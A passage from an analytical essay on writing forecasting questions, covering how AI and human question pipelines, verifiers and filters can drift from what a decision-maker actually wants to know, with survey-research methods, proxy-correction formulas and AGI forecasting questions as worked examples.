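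Rewriting can also turn a question about a fact into one about opinion. One prompt was the claim that, by 2030, it will be physically possible to create an extinction-level virus and small actors will have the technology. The resulting question resolves yes if, by 2030, 60% of a panel of experts think such a pathogen is possible or probably will be within 70 years, and 30% think somebody could probably make one for under $5 million within the same period. It could resolve yes in 2030 even if no small actor has the technology until the 2090s.

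Some prompts changed less. The writers kept "70% global real GDP growth cumulatively over 3 years" almost word for word, because it already had a number, a time period and a source.

Of the 73 prompts in the published list, 15 have no finished question, three of them because another prompt was too similar. The unfinished prompts describe, among other things, a world that has not adequately increased its regulation of powerful AI, a destructive weapon nobody has conceived yet, and an economy that is "getting crazy". McCaslin and colleagues say that some were left unfinished for lack of time, and that material from interviewees who did not keep to the format was much harder, and sometimes impossible, to turn into questions. One unfinished prompt, about computing power and benchmark scores, looks fairly easy to define, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

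### Six ways a question can fail

*Best practices for question writing*, part of the AI Forecasting Dictionary (2019), lists six ways a question about technology can miss the uncertainty its writer had in mind.

Forecasting questions can be ambiguous in at least two ways. A term such as "AGI" may have several meanings, or the criteria may not cover something that could easily happen. For instance, a question might resolve yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. If an article finds this for a few kinds of speech but the opposite for most others, it is unclear how the question should resolve.

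A *spurious resolution*, a form of mismatch, satisfies a question's wording but not its intention. The Dictionary adapts an example from a question used by Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, on whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill someone. If a battleship had accidentally run over a fishing boat and killed someone aboard, the question would have resolved yes, although it was presumably about conflict between states.

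A *trivial pathway* is harder to notice because the question may resolve exactly as its writer intended. Suppose somebody asks when an AI system will play Angry Birds better than any human, hoping to learn how fast AI is improving at physical reasoning. A forecaster finds that few people enter the yearly competition and concludes that the answer depends on whether anyone with money and skill takes an interest. The forecast may be excellent, but it contains almost no information about physical reasoning. Q has the same weakness if the cyber agency is about to lose the staff who write its attribution reports, because forecasters would then be predicting the agency's staffing more than the attackers' abilities.

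The Dictionary also warns about questions on which forecasters score best by lying. The standard example is whether the world will end in a given year. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the world ends and 0 if it survives. Forecasters can receive a score only if the world survives, so they do best by reporting the lowest probability the platform allows, whatever they believe.

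The remaining failure, *failed parameter tuning*, is setting a number that does not maximize uncertainty. For example, it is pointless to ask whether global investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion when the real uncertainty lies between about $30 billion and $100 billion. Maximizing uncertainty is sound advice for a tournament, because an organizer who wants to rank forecasters learns far more from an open question than from a nearly certain one. Under the Brier score, reporting p instead of the true probability q raises the expected penalty by (p − q)². On a nearly certain question, two competent forecasters might say 95% and 99%. If one of them is exactly right, the other's expected penalty is only 0.0016 higher. On an open question they might say 40% and 60%, and the difference is 0.04, which is 25 times as much.

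A principal may instead want a forecast near 0% or 100%. For the hospital board, a forecast of 97% or 3% for C would settle the argument, and one of 30% does not. Tuning the threshold can also replace a meaningful number with an arbitrary one. Suppose the board's engineers believe that five attributed intrusions would prove that attackers have mastered hospital systems, and forecasters expect about forty. "At least five" is then almost certain to resolve yes, so a writer who follows the Dictionary's advice raises the number to forty. The board receives a forecast near 50% about a threshold its engineers don't care about, instead of a forecast near 100% about the one they chose.

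### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that automates the whole process. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, and wanted a large set of hard, varied questions for comparing AI forecasters.

The process started with 2,500 "seed" texts, made up of 2,000 recent news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for S&P 500 companies. Without such texts, the language models tended to repeat themselves, suggest topics too broad to resolve, or drift away from current events. For each seed, an AI agent with web access proposed up to seven rough questions, for a total of 14,073. In earlier experiments without web research, models had invented sources and asked about things that could no longer happen, such as whether a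 space mission would fly in 2025 after its launch had moved to 2026.

Another agent then rewrote every rough question with definitions, a source and resolution criteria. Under the researchers' published instructions, if a concept is hard to define, the agent may use one part of it to stand for the whole, which can remove content from the question. In their example, a question about war between China and Taiwan becomes one about whether either side fires more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define than "war". But a naval blockade would resolve the new question no, and an exchange of fire that both sides quickly ended could resolve it yes.

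The researchers also told the agent that "faithfulness to the original question is desirable" but that quality by their criteria came first. It should be willing to move numerical thresholds to where the outcome was most uncertain, ideally so that the final forecast would fall between 30% and 70%. If forecasters expected forty intrusions, an agent following this instruction would change the hospital engineers' threshold of five.

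Four more agents, called verifiers, then examined each finished question.

| Verifier | What it assessed | What a question needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether more research should improve a forecast, and whether two good forecasters could differ by 20 points | "Great", the highest of four grades |
| Ambiguity | Whether ten readers would agree on the outcome, and whether a technicality could defeat the question's spirit | "Great" |
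| Resolvability | Whether an AI agent could find the source and settle the answer | "Very certainly yes", meaning above 95% |
| Forecast | How probable a yes was | Nothing, because the researchers dropped a planned cut at 2% and 98% that would have removed few questions |

After the verifiers and a check for duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the drafts. The researchers report only the total, which doesn't show which verifier rejected the most.

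The ambiguity verifier came closest to checking for mismatch, since it looked for technicalities that could make a question resolve against its spirit. But it was given only the finished question, with its background and criteria. If the previous agent had already replaced a question about war with one about ten missiles, the verifier could only check for technicalities that went against the spirit of the missile question. The agents that later resolved the questions were told to read the criteria extremely literally and to put them above any reasonable interpretation. This is fair to forecasters, who need to know what they are predicting, but any mismatch the verifier missed will affect the answer.

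None of the verifiers compared a question with what a principal had asked for. Bosse and colleagues list being relevant to decisions and being interesting as secondary qualities, and explain that usefulness depends on the decision-maker and the context. Their primary qualities for a single question are that it resolves unambiguously and soon, separates good forecasters from bad ones, and doesn't have a nearly certain answer in advance.

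This ranking is reasonable for a benchmark, where the agents are not working from anyone's request and so cannot misrepresent it. The researchers did want the question set as a whole to be consequential, meaning that it should exercise skills that carry over to important uses. To check, they sorted the questions by topic and found that more than half were about regulation, government policy, economics or international security. But a question on an important topic may not be important itself. One of the questions on climate diplomacy was whether the closing session of the COP30 summit would start on or after a particular Sunday.

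### How good the questions were

An expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand and judged that three needed annulment. Two of these relied on sources that did not publish the necessary data, and a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for the third. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that 3.9% of all their questions need annulment (4/102, after adding one to the count and two to the total to allow for the small sample). Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

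The AI system may well be better than Metaculus on this measure, but a sample of 100 is too small to establish this, since the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. The comparison is also uneven because all of the AI system's questions resolved within eleven weeks, whereas many on Metaculus stay open for years, leaving more time for sources to disappear and for situations to arise that the criteria don't cover.

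The researchers resolved the questions using three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the three disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, the researchers added an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Judged against the human expert, the system made four errors in 100 questions, an estimated error rate of 4.9% (interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Two errors were wrong answers and two were missed annulments, so the system caught only one of the three questions that needed annulling. Gemini tended to accept a search engine's snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. The agents also struggled when the answer was in a searchable database, or when they had to establish that an obscure event had not happened, because web search results look much the same whether an event went unreported or never occurred.

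Other expert forecasters rated 149 questions, all of which had earned top grades from the AI verifiers. They accepted 75.2%, rejected 16.8% as resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The experts did not judge whether the answers would help anyone make a decision, so the share that a principal would find unhelpful could be higher or lower.

The questions did serve their main purpose. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on them (lower is better), and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. Since 29% of the questions resolved yes, a forecaster who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. On a subset of 500, researching a few smaller questions before answering the main one improved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.132. These results suggest that more capable models and more research produce better scores on the set, which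 is good evidence that it works as a benchmark. They don't show whether the questions are useful to a principal.

### Questions made from the news

Even with perfect criteria, a yes-or-no question can only cover an event that somebody has already thought of. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that the most important developments are often "unknown unknowns" that nobody has listed. They therefore trained a model, OpenForecaster, on open-ended questions such as "Which company will the US Government buy a >5% stake in by September 2025?" The forecaster has to name a company and give a probability. This form might suit a board that doesn't know which risk to ask about.

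Training the model required many questions with known answers, so the questions were based on events that newspapers had already reported. One language model wrote three questions for each of 248,321 articles, taking the answers word for word from the text. Another model then discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer, kept the best one per article, and removed hints that gave the answer away.

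| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 |
| Clearly answered by the article | 295,274 |
| Best question per article | 157,260 |
| Hints removed | 150,500 |
| Short answers without numbers | 62,279 |
| Resolving from 2024 onwards | 52,183 |

The filters made training more efficient. When only the hints were removed, the model needed three times as much data and computing to perform equally well. But the restriction to short answers without numbers, usually names or places, removed 59% of the questions that reached it. "Who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine?" can pass this filter, but "How many days will the hospital's systems be down?" cannot, even though the length of the outage is what the board's finance director and medical director disagree about.

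News coverage had already biased the questions before any filter ran, because newspapers report events that occurred and seldom report dull non-events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines earlier sets of questions made from news. Two of its four authors also worked on OpenForecaster. Many of the questions are so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand. One example is whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that example's set are like this, though they call the judgment subjective.

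They also describe a subtler gap, which appears when a company closes and reporters stop writing about it. Few articles can then prompt a question about its revenue later in the year. The answer would be zero, and an investor would have badly wanted to know it. Hospitals probably create a similar gap when they keep an intrusion quiet or stop one before it becomes news.

### Adding importance to the filter

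If the trouble is that nobody checks for importance, a designer could add such a check. Hillebrandt (2026), in *Paper-to-Forecast*, does this with a 13-stage system that turns research papers into forecasting questions, using FutureSearch's tools. An AI agent gives each question a score from 0 to 100 for importance, which means asking whether the answer would change policy or the use of resources. It also scores how little existing research covers the question (neglectedness), how feasible a meaningful forecast is (tractability), and whether the event would come soon, suddenly and without warning (soon, sudden and sharp). The scores combine as follows:

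priority = 0.25 × importance + 0.25 × neglectedness + 0.20 × tractability + 0.10 × (soon + sudden + sharp)

A question needs a score of at least 60 to continue. With these weights, a question that scores 100 on importance and 45 on everything else gets 25 + 33.75 = 58.75 and drops out, while a question that scores 0 on importance can get as much as 75. The scores may be correlated in practice, but the formula does not guarantee that an important question scores higher than a trivial one.

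The order of the filters also matters. The system first ranks the drafts on uncertainty, difficulty and whether public data could resolve them, and scores only the top few for importance. For a paper about AI agents capable of cyberattacks, the first filter reduced 75 drafts to 15, the priority filter reduced those to five, and later checks left three. Any important draft among the 60 removed by the first filter would never have received an importance score.

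Hillebrandt's system checks for mismatch more thoroughly than most. One agent reviews each surviving question as a hostile expert would, another searches for loopholes and extreme cases, and a third repairs or discards the questions that fail. There is no evidence yet on how accurate the forecasts are, because the questions resolve in late 2027. Hillebrandt also notes that papers with few concrete predictions produce fewer questions. A paper arguing that nobody understands a risk well enough to make predictions might produce none, even if it is the one a board most needs to read.

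### When the principal's question has no answer to look up

The losses are easier to see when real decision-makers make the request. The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, collects questions that matter to charitable funders. For The Unjournal's *Metaculus Questions*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 drafted forecasting questions about measuring wellbeing. People still have to review these drafts before posting them.

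One request is for the conversion rate between two units, DALYs and WELLBYs. Health economists use DALYs to count years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Wellbeing researchers use WELLBYs, each equal to one point on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction for one year. A funder choosing between malaria nets and therapy needs to know how many WELLBYs one DALY is worth, and current estimates run from 2 to 15. According to the critique under the draft, no objective fact would settle the answer. Its suggested replacement is to ask which conversion factor Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, will adopt by 2028.

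Anyone could resolve that version by looking up what Founders Pledge did. But funders wanted to know which factor is right, and the new question is about which factor one organization will use. If Founders Pledge had made the request, the forecast would be circular, because it would be asking others to predict its own choice and would prove them right by adopting whatever number they predicted. Another draft changes in the same way, from whether analysts "should" rely mainly on life satisfaction to whether the major organizations "will" do so by 2030.

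A summary table then rates five drafts for suitability. Three get a "Yes", one a "Maybe" because it needs reframing, and one a "Probably not" because it is "too hypothetical" with unclear resolution. The draft about the two units gets a "Yes" because it is the most concrete and is directly useful to funders. The reasons given for the other four concern only whether someone could define, frame or resolve the question. These criteria are defensible for choosing what to post on Metaculus, but they would be a poor way to choose which of the funders' questions deserve more thought.

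### Which requests probably disappear

None of these projects reports what kinds of requests its filters remove, so the table below is inferred from their rules. It lists questions the hospital board might ask, each with a rule that would probably eliminate it or force a rewrite.

| The board asks | Rule likely to stop it |
|---|---|
| Will our own hospitals lose their systems? | Only public sources can resolve a question |
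| How many days would we be down? | The answer must not be a number |
| Would backups have saved us? | The question must not be too hypothetical |
| Could one attack close every hospital in the country within ten years? | Questions must resolve soon and must not have nearly certain answers |
| How much risk to patients may we accept to save 1 million? | There must be a fact to look up |

No single system applies all five rules, and a good writer can make some of these questions usable. "How many days?" becomes a yes-or-no question once somebody picks a threshold, and an auditor with access to the hospitals' records could resolve the question about the board's own systems. Neither approach works for the question about acceptable risk, because it asks the board to make a value judgment.

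The filters also remove many questions that should be removed. Most of the 449,689 drafts that Chandak and colleagues discarded first were probably bad questions, with answers the source articles did not support. Leaving questions out of a benchmark also loses nobody's request, because nobody had asked them. The danger arises when people reuse the same methods to advise a principal, because the filters then apply to things the principal wants to know, and the remaining questions look rigorous whether or not they are relevant.

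A designer could measure this loss with fairly little effort by saving the drafts that the filters reject, mixing a random sample of them with the drafts that pass, and asking the principal to rank them all by usefulness without knowing which were which. If the principal ranked many rejected drafts above the accepted ones, the filters would be discarding content relevant to the principal's decision. The designer could then give a verifier the principal's original request along with the finished question. The verifiers in Bosse and colleagues' system never had the original request.

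## Checking whether the question measures the intended concept

Given the board's request, a verifier could detect that Q is about a national agency's announcements, while the board asked about a threat to its own hospitals. But it couldn't determine how often the announcements would fail to match that threat, or whether the forecasters and the board interpret Q the same way. Survey researchers have studied both problems for decades, because they too must rely on answers to questions to learn about the world.

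### Specification error

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many hospitals could keep treating patients without their computers, and asks a random sample of hospitals whether they have offline backups. The sample may by chance contain too many well-prepared hospitals, which is *sampling error*. Some administrators may misread the question and count a nightly copy on a server still connected to the network. Even if the ministry asks every hospital and every administrator understands the question, the total may still be too high, because some hospitals have offline backups but have never managed to restore their systems from them. Survey researchers call this mismatch between the concept they want to measure and the one their question measures *specification error*.

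Quadrupling the sample halves the typical sampling error, and defining "offline" reduces misreading. Neither reduces specification error, and a large, carefully worded survey may hide it by making the wrong figure look reliable.

*The total survey error framework*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides survey errors into those that depend on whom researchers talk to and those that depend on what they learn from the conversations. Specification error is of the second kind, so talking to more people doesn't reduce it. Similarly, averaging more people's forecasts cancels out some of their individual mistakes about Q but doesn't narrow the gap between Q and C.

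### How differently people read plain questions

Researchers can check for misreading by asking people what they thought a question meant. *Determining Which Questions Are Best*, a paper from the redesign of the US government's main employment survey, describes adding follow-up questions to find out whether people understand particular words as the designer intended. The survey researcher William Belson used this technique extensively in work published in 1981 and found that people often interpret ordinary words more broadly or more narrowly than the designer meant.

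An experiment can show how much such differences change the answers. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) had professional interviewers ask 227 Americans the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. The questions came from surveys by government agencies, which had already pretested them and published definitions of the main terms. Five were about housing, such as how many bedrooms the home had, and five about purchases, such as whether the person had bought furniture in the past year.

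In the first interview, the interviewers read out each question and refused to explain it. If somebody asked what a word meant, they replied with phrases like "Whatever it means to you." For the second interview, the researchers randomly assigned about half the people to the same procedure. The others spoke to interviewers who could say anything to help them understand the question as its designers intended.

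| | No explanation in second interview | Explanation allowed in second interview |
|---|---|---|
| People | 118 | 109 |
| Answers that changed between interviews | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Listed purchases that fitted the official definition, first interview | 56% | 58% |
| The same, second interview | 57% | 95% |

So without help, more than four in ten of the purchases people listed did not belong in the category they were asked about. The agency used "moving expenses" to mean fees paid to professional movers, but people counted truck hire, gas and motel rooms. Many counted their phone bills when asked whether they had bought a telephone or accessories. One person said that five people lived in the home, then changed the answer to four after learning that a sister away at college did not count.

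Better wording would fix some of this. Most of the misunderstandings about moving concerned just two parts of the definition. But the misunderstandings about furniture were spread over 23 of the 26 parts, and a question that mentioned all 26 would be unreadable.

People also rarely noticed that they needed help. The researchers transcribed 17 of the second interviews in which explanation was allowed. In these, people asked for clarification on only 6 of 165 questions, and the interviewers volunteered it for almost all the rest. A question writer therefore can't conclude from a lack of queries that forecasters agree about Q.

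In this experiment, the interviewers who could explain also warned people at the start that official definitions might differ from their own, so the warning may account for part of the effect. The researchers also had no receipts or other records to check the answers against. In an earlier laboratory experiment, published in 1997, they knew the correct answers because participants answered about fictional people. When the fictional case fitted the question easily, answers were extremely accurate whether or not interviewers could explain. When it fitted awkwardly, as when someone babysits for several families and it is unclear whether that counts as more than one job, explanation made answers "almost 60 percent more accurate", but it also made the interviews more than three times as long.

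The main result held up in a national face-to-face survey, reported by West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* Answers were again better when interviewers could explain the questions, with little sign that results came to depend more on who did the interviewing. The result is less certain to apply to forecasting. Hubbard, Antoun and Conrad (2012) pointed out in *Conversational interviewing and the comprehension of opinion questions* that researchers had shown the benefit for questions about facts and behavior but not for opinions, and a forecast is arguably closer to an opinion.

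Forecasting platforms also handle definitions differently from survey interviews, by giving everyone the full criteria. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* calls the equivalent practice in interviews clearly undesirable, because it burdens people who don't need the explanation. Forecasters have more reason to read the criteria than phone survey respondents do, since forecasters' scores depend on it.

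Even people who read a question perfectly would only be answering according to its official definition, which may be the wrong one. A researcher who wanted to know how many people a household feeds over a year would lose information if the count excluded the sister at college. Similarly, forecasters who read every word of Q's criteria would all forecast the agency's announcements.

### Giving the proxy too much weight

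Once principals have the forecast, they can make a different mistake by treating the proxy as the thing they care about. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) studied this in decision analysis, where a proxy is usually called a *proxy attribute*. In the experiments in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, people tended to give a proxy more weight than the objective behind it justified.

Suppose the hospital board would pay 100,000 to avoid one day without its clinical systems, and each extra point on a security audit reduces expected downtime by 0.02 days. An extra point is then worth 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000. A board that looks only at audit scores and prices might well pay 10,000 a point because security is important. That is five times what a point is worth, although each board member might give a sensible answer if asked about downtime directly.

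Supplying a number may make this worse. Conlon (2025, *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*) ran an experiment that fixed what each feature of an option was worth to participants, so he knew how much attention each feature deserved. Participants reacted much more to some features than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable feature greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. If boards behave like these participants, a board that receives a forecast of Q will think more about attributed intrusions and less about the length of an outage, for which it has no forecast.

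### From a forecast of Q to a probability of C

The board can discount the proxy explicitly if it has estimates of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Call them h and f. Q can resolve yes in two ways. C may hold, in which case Q resolves yes with probability h, or C may not hold, in which case Q resolves yes with probability f. Adding the two gives

P(Q) = h × P(C) + f × (1 − P(C)) = f + (h − f) × P(C)

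and solving for the probability the board wants gives

P(C) = (P(Q) − f) / (h − f).

Suppose forecasters put Q at 31%. The table shows what that implies about C under four pairs of rates, and whether the board should then pay 1 million for backups that would prevent the whole loss.

| h | f | Implied P(C) | Buy if an attack costs 2.5 million? | Buy if it costs 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 30% | No | Yes |
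| 0.5 | 0.16 | 44% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 5% | No | No |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −9% | Impossible | Impossible |

The same forecast can support either decision, depending on rates that the forecasters did not give. The last row is a useful check because P(Q) must lie between f and h. If the formula gives a negative probability or one above 100%, the forecast and the assumed rates cannot all be right.

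The formula also magnifies errors in the forecast, because it divides by h − f. Each percentage point of error in P(Q) becomes about 1.4 points in P(C) when h is 0.8 and f is 0.1, and about 2.9 points when h is 0.5 and f is 0.16. When h equals f, Q carries no information about C and the formula is undefined.

The three inputs must reflect the same information. Suppose C has a probability of 30% and the agency then loses most of the staff who write its attribution reports. The hit rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.05. Well-informed forecasters lower their forecast for Q from 31% to 15.5%. If the board doesn't know about the staff losses and keeps using the old rates, it will calculate a probability for C of about 8% and wrongly conclude that the danger has almost gone, although only the agency's staffing has changed.

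### Where the two rates could come from

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for errors in medical tests. If an antibody test detects 90% of past infections and wrongly flags 2% of people who were never infected, and 5% of a sample tests positive, then about 3.4% of the sample has been infected. This works because laboratories can measure both rates in advance by testing blood from people whose infection history they know.

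Nobody has a set of years with known answers on which to test Q, though the board could look at the past. If its hospitals had lost their systems in three of the last ten years, and a question like Q would have resolved yes before two of those three, the estimated hit rate would be 67%. With only three cases, however, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 99%. Adding other hospital groups would help less than it seems to, because the agency makes one set of announcements a year for the whole country, so ten years give only ten answers to Q however many hospitals are included. Those years may also be a poor guide because attackers had no AI agents for most of them.

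The board could also ask forecasters for the rates, as two conditional forecasts of Q, one if C occurs and one if it does not. Only one of these can be scored. AI systems may be weaker at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

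So h and f will usually be guesses, and the board should treat them as ranges. If h is between 0.5 and 0.8 and f is between 0.10 and 0.16, a 31% forecast for Q is compatible with a probability for C of 23% to 53%. The board should also ask the forecasters for C itself, and have its own auditor resolve that question a year later. If the direct forecast falls well outside the calculated range, somebody has misjudged one of the rates, and it is worth finding out which before spending 1 million.

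### Confirmed and actual COVID-19 cases

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who wanted to know how many infections there would be often got forecasts of confirmed cases instead. Confirmed case counts were easy to look up, but they depended on how many people got tested as well as how many had the virus.

Suppose 100,000 people catch the virus in one week and tests find 10% of them. The next week 80,000 people catch it, but expanded testing finds 20% of them. Confirmed cases rise from 10,000 to 16,000, so a question on whether they would pass 15,000 resolves yes without dispute, even though the epidemic is shrinking.

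The alternatives had problems too. Excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in a normal year, include people who died of the virus without being tested. But they also depend on how many people stayed off the roads and how much COVID-19 precautions suppressed influenza. Antibody surveys come closest to counting infections, but their results depend on who takes part, how accurate the test is and when the researchers draw the blood. A question writer also can't be sure that anyone will publish a survey before the deadline. Forecasters have to predict all of these things too, so a question that measures the concept better may get worse forecasts.

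Researchers could estimate the size of this mismatch by comparing the official count with an antibody survey to see what share of infections the count had missed. But the estimate went out of date as testing changed, for example when people began testing themselves at home without reporting the results.

The best substitute depended on the decision. A hospital manager planning beds might have found a forecast of COVID-19 admissions more useful, because admissions count the patients who need a bed, even though they leave out most infections.

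### Asking the principal what a yes would mean

When nobody can measure the rates, a question writer can still look for the most important mismatches. The three tests below adapt methods from survey research, and applying them to forecasting questions is a proposal.

In the simplest test, which takes a few minutes, the writer shows each board member the finished wording of Q and asks them to complete two sentences: "If this resolves yes, we will know that..." and "If this resolves no, we will know that..." Asking whether the question is clear isn't enough, because people who have misunderstood a question seldom realize it.

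Suppose the finance director writes that a no would mean "AI attacks on hospitals are still rare". That doesn't follow, since the agency may know of many attacks and have published nothing. The writer can then ask the director for one way Q could resolve no while the board's hospitals were in danger, and one way it could resolve yes while they were safe. A director who quickly thinks of both understands that Q is a proxy for C, but one who can't think of either will probably read a forecast of Q as a forecast of C.

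This test shows whether the board understands the gap, but not how wide it is. Directors may also give the answer they think the writer wants, so it's better to collect their sentences in writing before anyone discusses them.

### Interviewing the forecasters

In a *cognitive interview*, a researcher asks people to think aloud as they answer a question, restate it in their own words, and explain what they took particular terms to mean. For Q, the interviewer would ask what the forecaster counted as an intrusion and whether a report by a private security company would be enough.

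Above all, the interviewer should find out whether the forecaster is forecasting Q as worded. Suppose eight out of ten forecasters are, and they give it 20% because the agency publishes little. The other two think the question is about whether the attacks will happen, and they give 60%. The average is 28%, which is a forecast of neither event, and someone who sees only the average can't tell that the forecasters read the question differently.

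The interviews also show what the forecasts depend on. If most forecasters talk mainly about the agency's staffing and hardly mention attackers, a change in the forecast will seldom reflect new information about the threat.

A few interviews are usually enough to discover common misreadings. If one forecaster in five shares a certain misreading, the chance of finding it at least once is 67% in five interviews and 89% in ten. Ten interviews are far too few to estimate how common the misreading is. A platform could estimate that by asking a random sample of forecasters, right after they answer, what would make the question resolve yes.

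If the forecasters are AI systems, the interviews cost almost nothing. But a model's explanation of how it interpreted a question may not match how it produced its forecast. Asking it for a forecast under each of several invented sets of facts is probably more informative than asking it for an explanation.

### Boundary cases

In the laboratory experiment, misunderstandings caused problems in the cases that didn't fit the question neatly. A question writer can invent such cases in advance, as short stories about what happens up to 30 June and in the year after it. The board members decide whether each story is one they wanted a warning about, without seeing how the criteria would treat it. Someone else, who has read only the criteria, decides how Q would resolve.

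| By 30 June | In the following year | Board wanted a warning | Q resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency attributes seven intrusions to AI agents | An AI agent wipes the records system at one of the board's hospitals | Yes | Yes |
| It attributes six, all through a program the board's hospitals don't use | Nothing happens | No | Yes |
| It attributes six in May | It withdraws four of them in July, and nothing happens | No | Yes |
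| It attributes four, each of which closed a hospital for a month | The board's largest hospital is the next to close | Yes | No |
| Security companies blame AI agents for twenty, but the agency is silent | An AI agent shuts down two of the board's hospitals | Yes | No |
| It attributes none, then five on 3 July | One of the board's hospitals goes down that week | Yes | No |
| An AI agent enters five hospitals through one supplier, which the agency reports as one incident | The same supplier's software brings down the board's systems | Yes | Disputed |
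| It attributes none | A criminal without any AI closes a hospital for a month | Directors disagree | No |

In this invented exercise, the criteria match the board's judgment on only one of eight stories. They produce two wrong yeses and three wrong noes, and one story is disputed. In the last story, the board members haven't settled whether they are worried about AI or about losing their systems, so rewriting Q wouldn't help until they do.

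Counting the disagreements by type helps the writer decide what to change. Here wrong noes are the most common type, so the writer might accept reports from named security companies as well as from the agency. That would raise the hit rate, but it might also raise the false-alarm rate and make conflicts between sources more common. The writer can test each new draft on the same stories to see which disagreements disappear and which are new.

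The counts aren't estimates of h and f, because the writer chose these stories for being awkward, and some of them may be very unlikely. To estimate h and f, the board's engineers would have to assign each story a probability and add the ordinary cases that the writer left out. Those probabilities would be guesses too, but it is easier to argue about whether the agency will stay silent than about whether h is 0.5 or 0.8.

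A language model can do a first round of this work by listing possible readings of a draft and inventing dozens of boundary cases. It will probably miss some problems, since some flawed questions got past FutureSearch's AI verifiers. A model that sees only the wording is also likely to miss misunderstandings that arise from a reader's own circumstances. Conrad and Schober argue that people have to work out both what a question's words mean and how they apply to their own lives. A model could not learn from the question about how many people live in a home that this household has a sister at college, or from Q that all the board's hospitals depend on one supplier.

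### Forecasting artificial general intelligence

Two of the best-known questions on Metaculus are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. One asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and the other asks the same about the first "general" one. Both were still open in the second half of 2026, when the median forecast was September 2027 for the weakly general system (about 1,800 forecasters) and November 2030 for the general one (about 1,900).

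These are forecasts of particular tests. According to the criteria reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the general system must, among other things, be able to pass a two-hour conversation in which judges try to unmask it as a machine, assemble a model of a 1979 Ferrari from instructions, and average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions. The weakly general system must do well on the SAT mathematics section after training on fewer than ten SAT papers, and explore every room of an old Atari game.

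Suppose the principal is a government that wants to know when AI will be able to do any office job. The question could wrongly resolve yes if a system passed every test but lost track of projects that take a month. It could also wrongly resolve no when a system can do all office work. The system might have no skill with robots and fail to build the car. Judges might identify it as an AI within seconds by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because its developer has trained it to refuse. Or the developer might never disclose how many SAT papers were in the training data, and nobody might run the other tests.

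In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. The nearly two thousand forecasters on the Metaculus questions may not disagree with Huang about the technology at all, because their forecasts have to allow for the model car. Somebody who saw only the questions' titles might think they disagreed with him by four years.

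Changes in these forecasts are hard to interpret for the same reason. In March 2026 the median for the general system was September 2032, so it moved almost two years closer within months. Forecasters may have become more impressed with AI, or more confident that somebody would stage the tests, or they may have been forecasting their own idea of AGI all along. Cognitive interviews with a few dozen of them would help distinguish these explanations.

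Boundary cases don't help a question measure the intended concept if they cover only its wording. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence...* had a deadline of 31 July 2026 and a careful list of exclusions. The list ruled out a government claiming "superintelligence" without using the term AGI, an official speaking in a personal capacity, and a French official saying that the United States had achieved AGI. These exclusions all clarify what counts as a declaration, and they should prevent many disputes. But the question would still resolve yes if a government made an official but baseless declaration for prestige.

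A market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, tries to forecast this mismatch. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves after the Metaculus question does, based on whether the market's creator is comfortable calling the system that triggered it AGI. The price implied a 76% chance that the creator would not be, but very few people had traded, so the figure means little. It is an estimate of the chance that there is no AGI when the Metaculus question resolves yes, which is different from the false-alarm rate, the chance that the question resolves yes when there is no AGI.

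The hospital board could commission a similar question alongside Q, on whether its members will say a year later that Q's answer guided them well. The board would have to resolve this question itself, using the discretion that Q's criteria are meant to remove. But if the forecast were low, the board would learn before spending any money that the forecasters don't think Q measures what the board wants to know.

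## Comparing answers to differently worded questions

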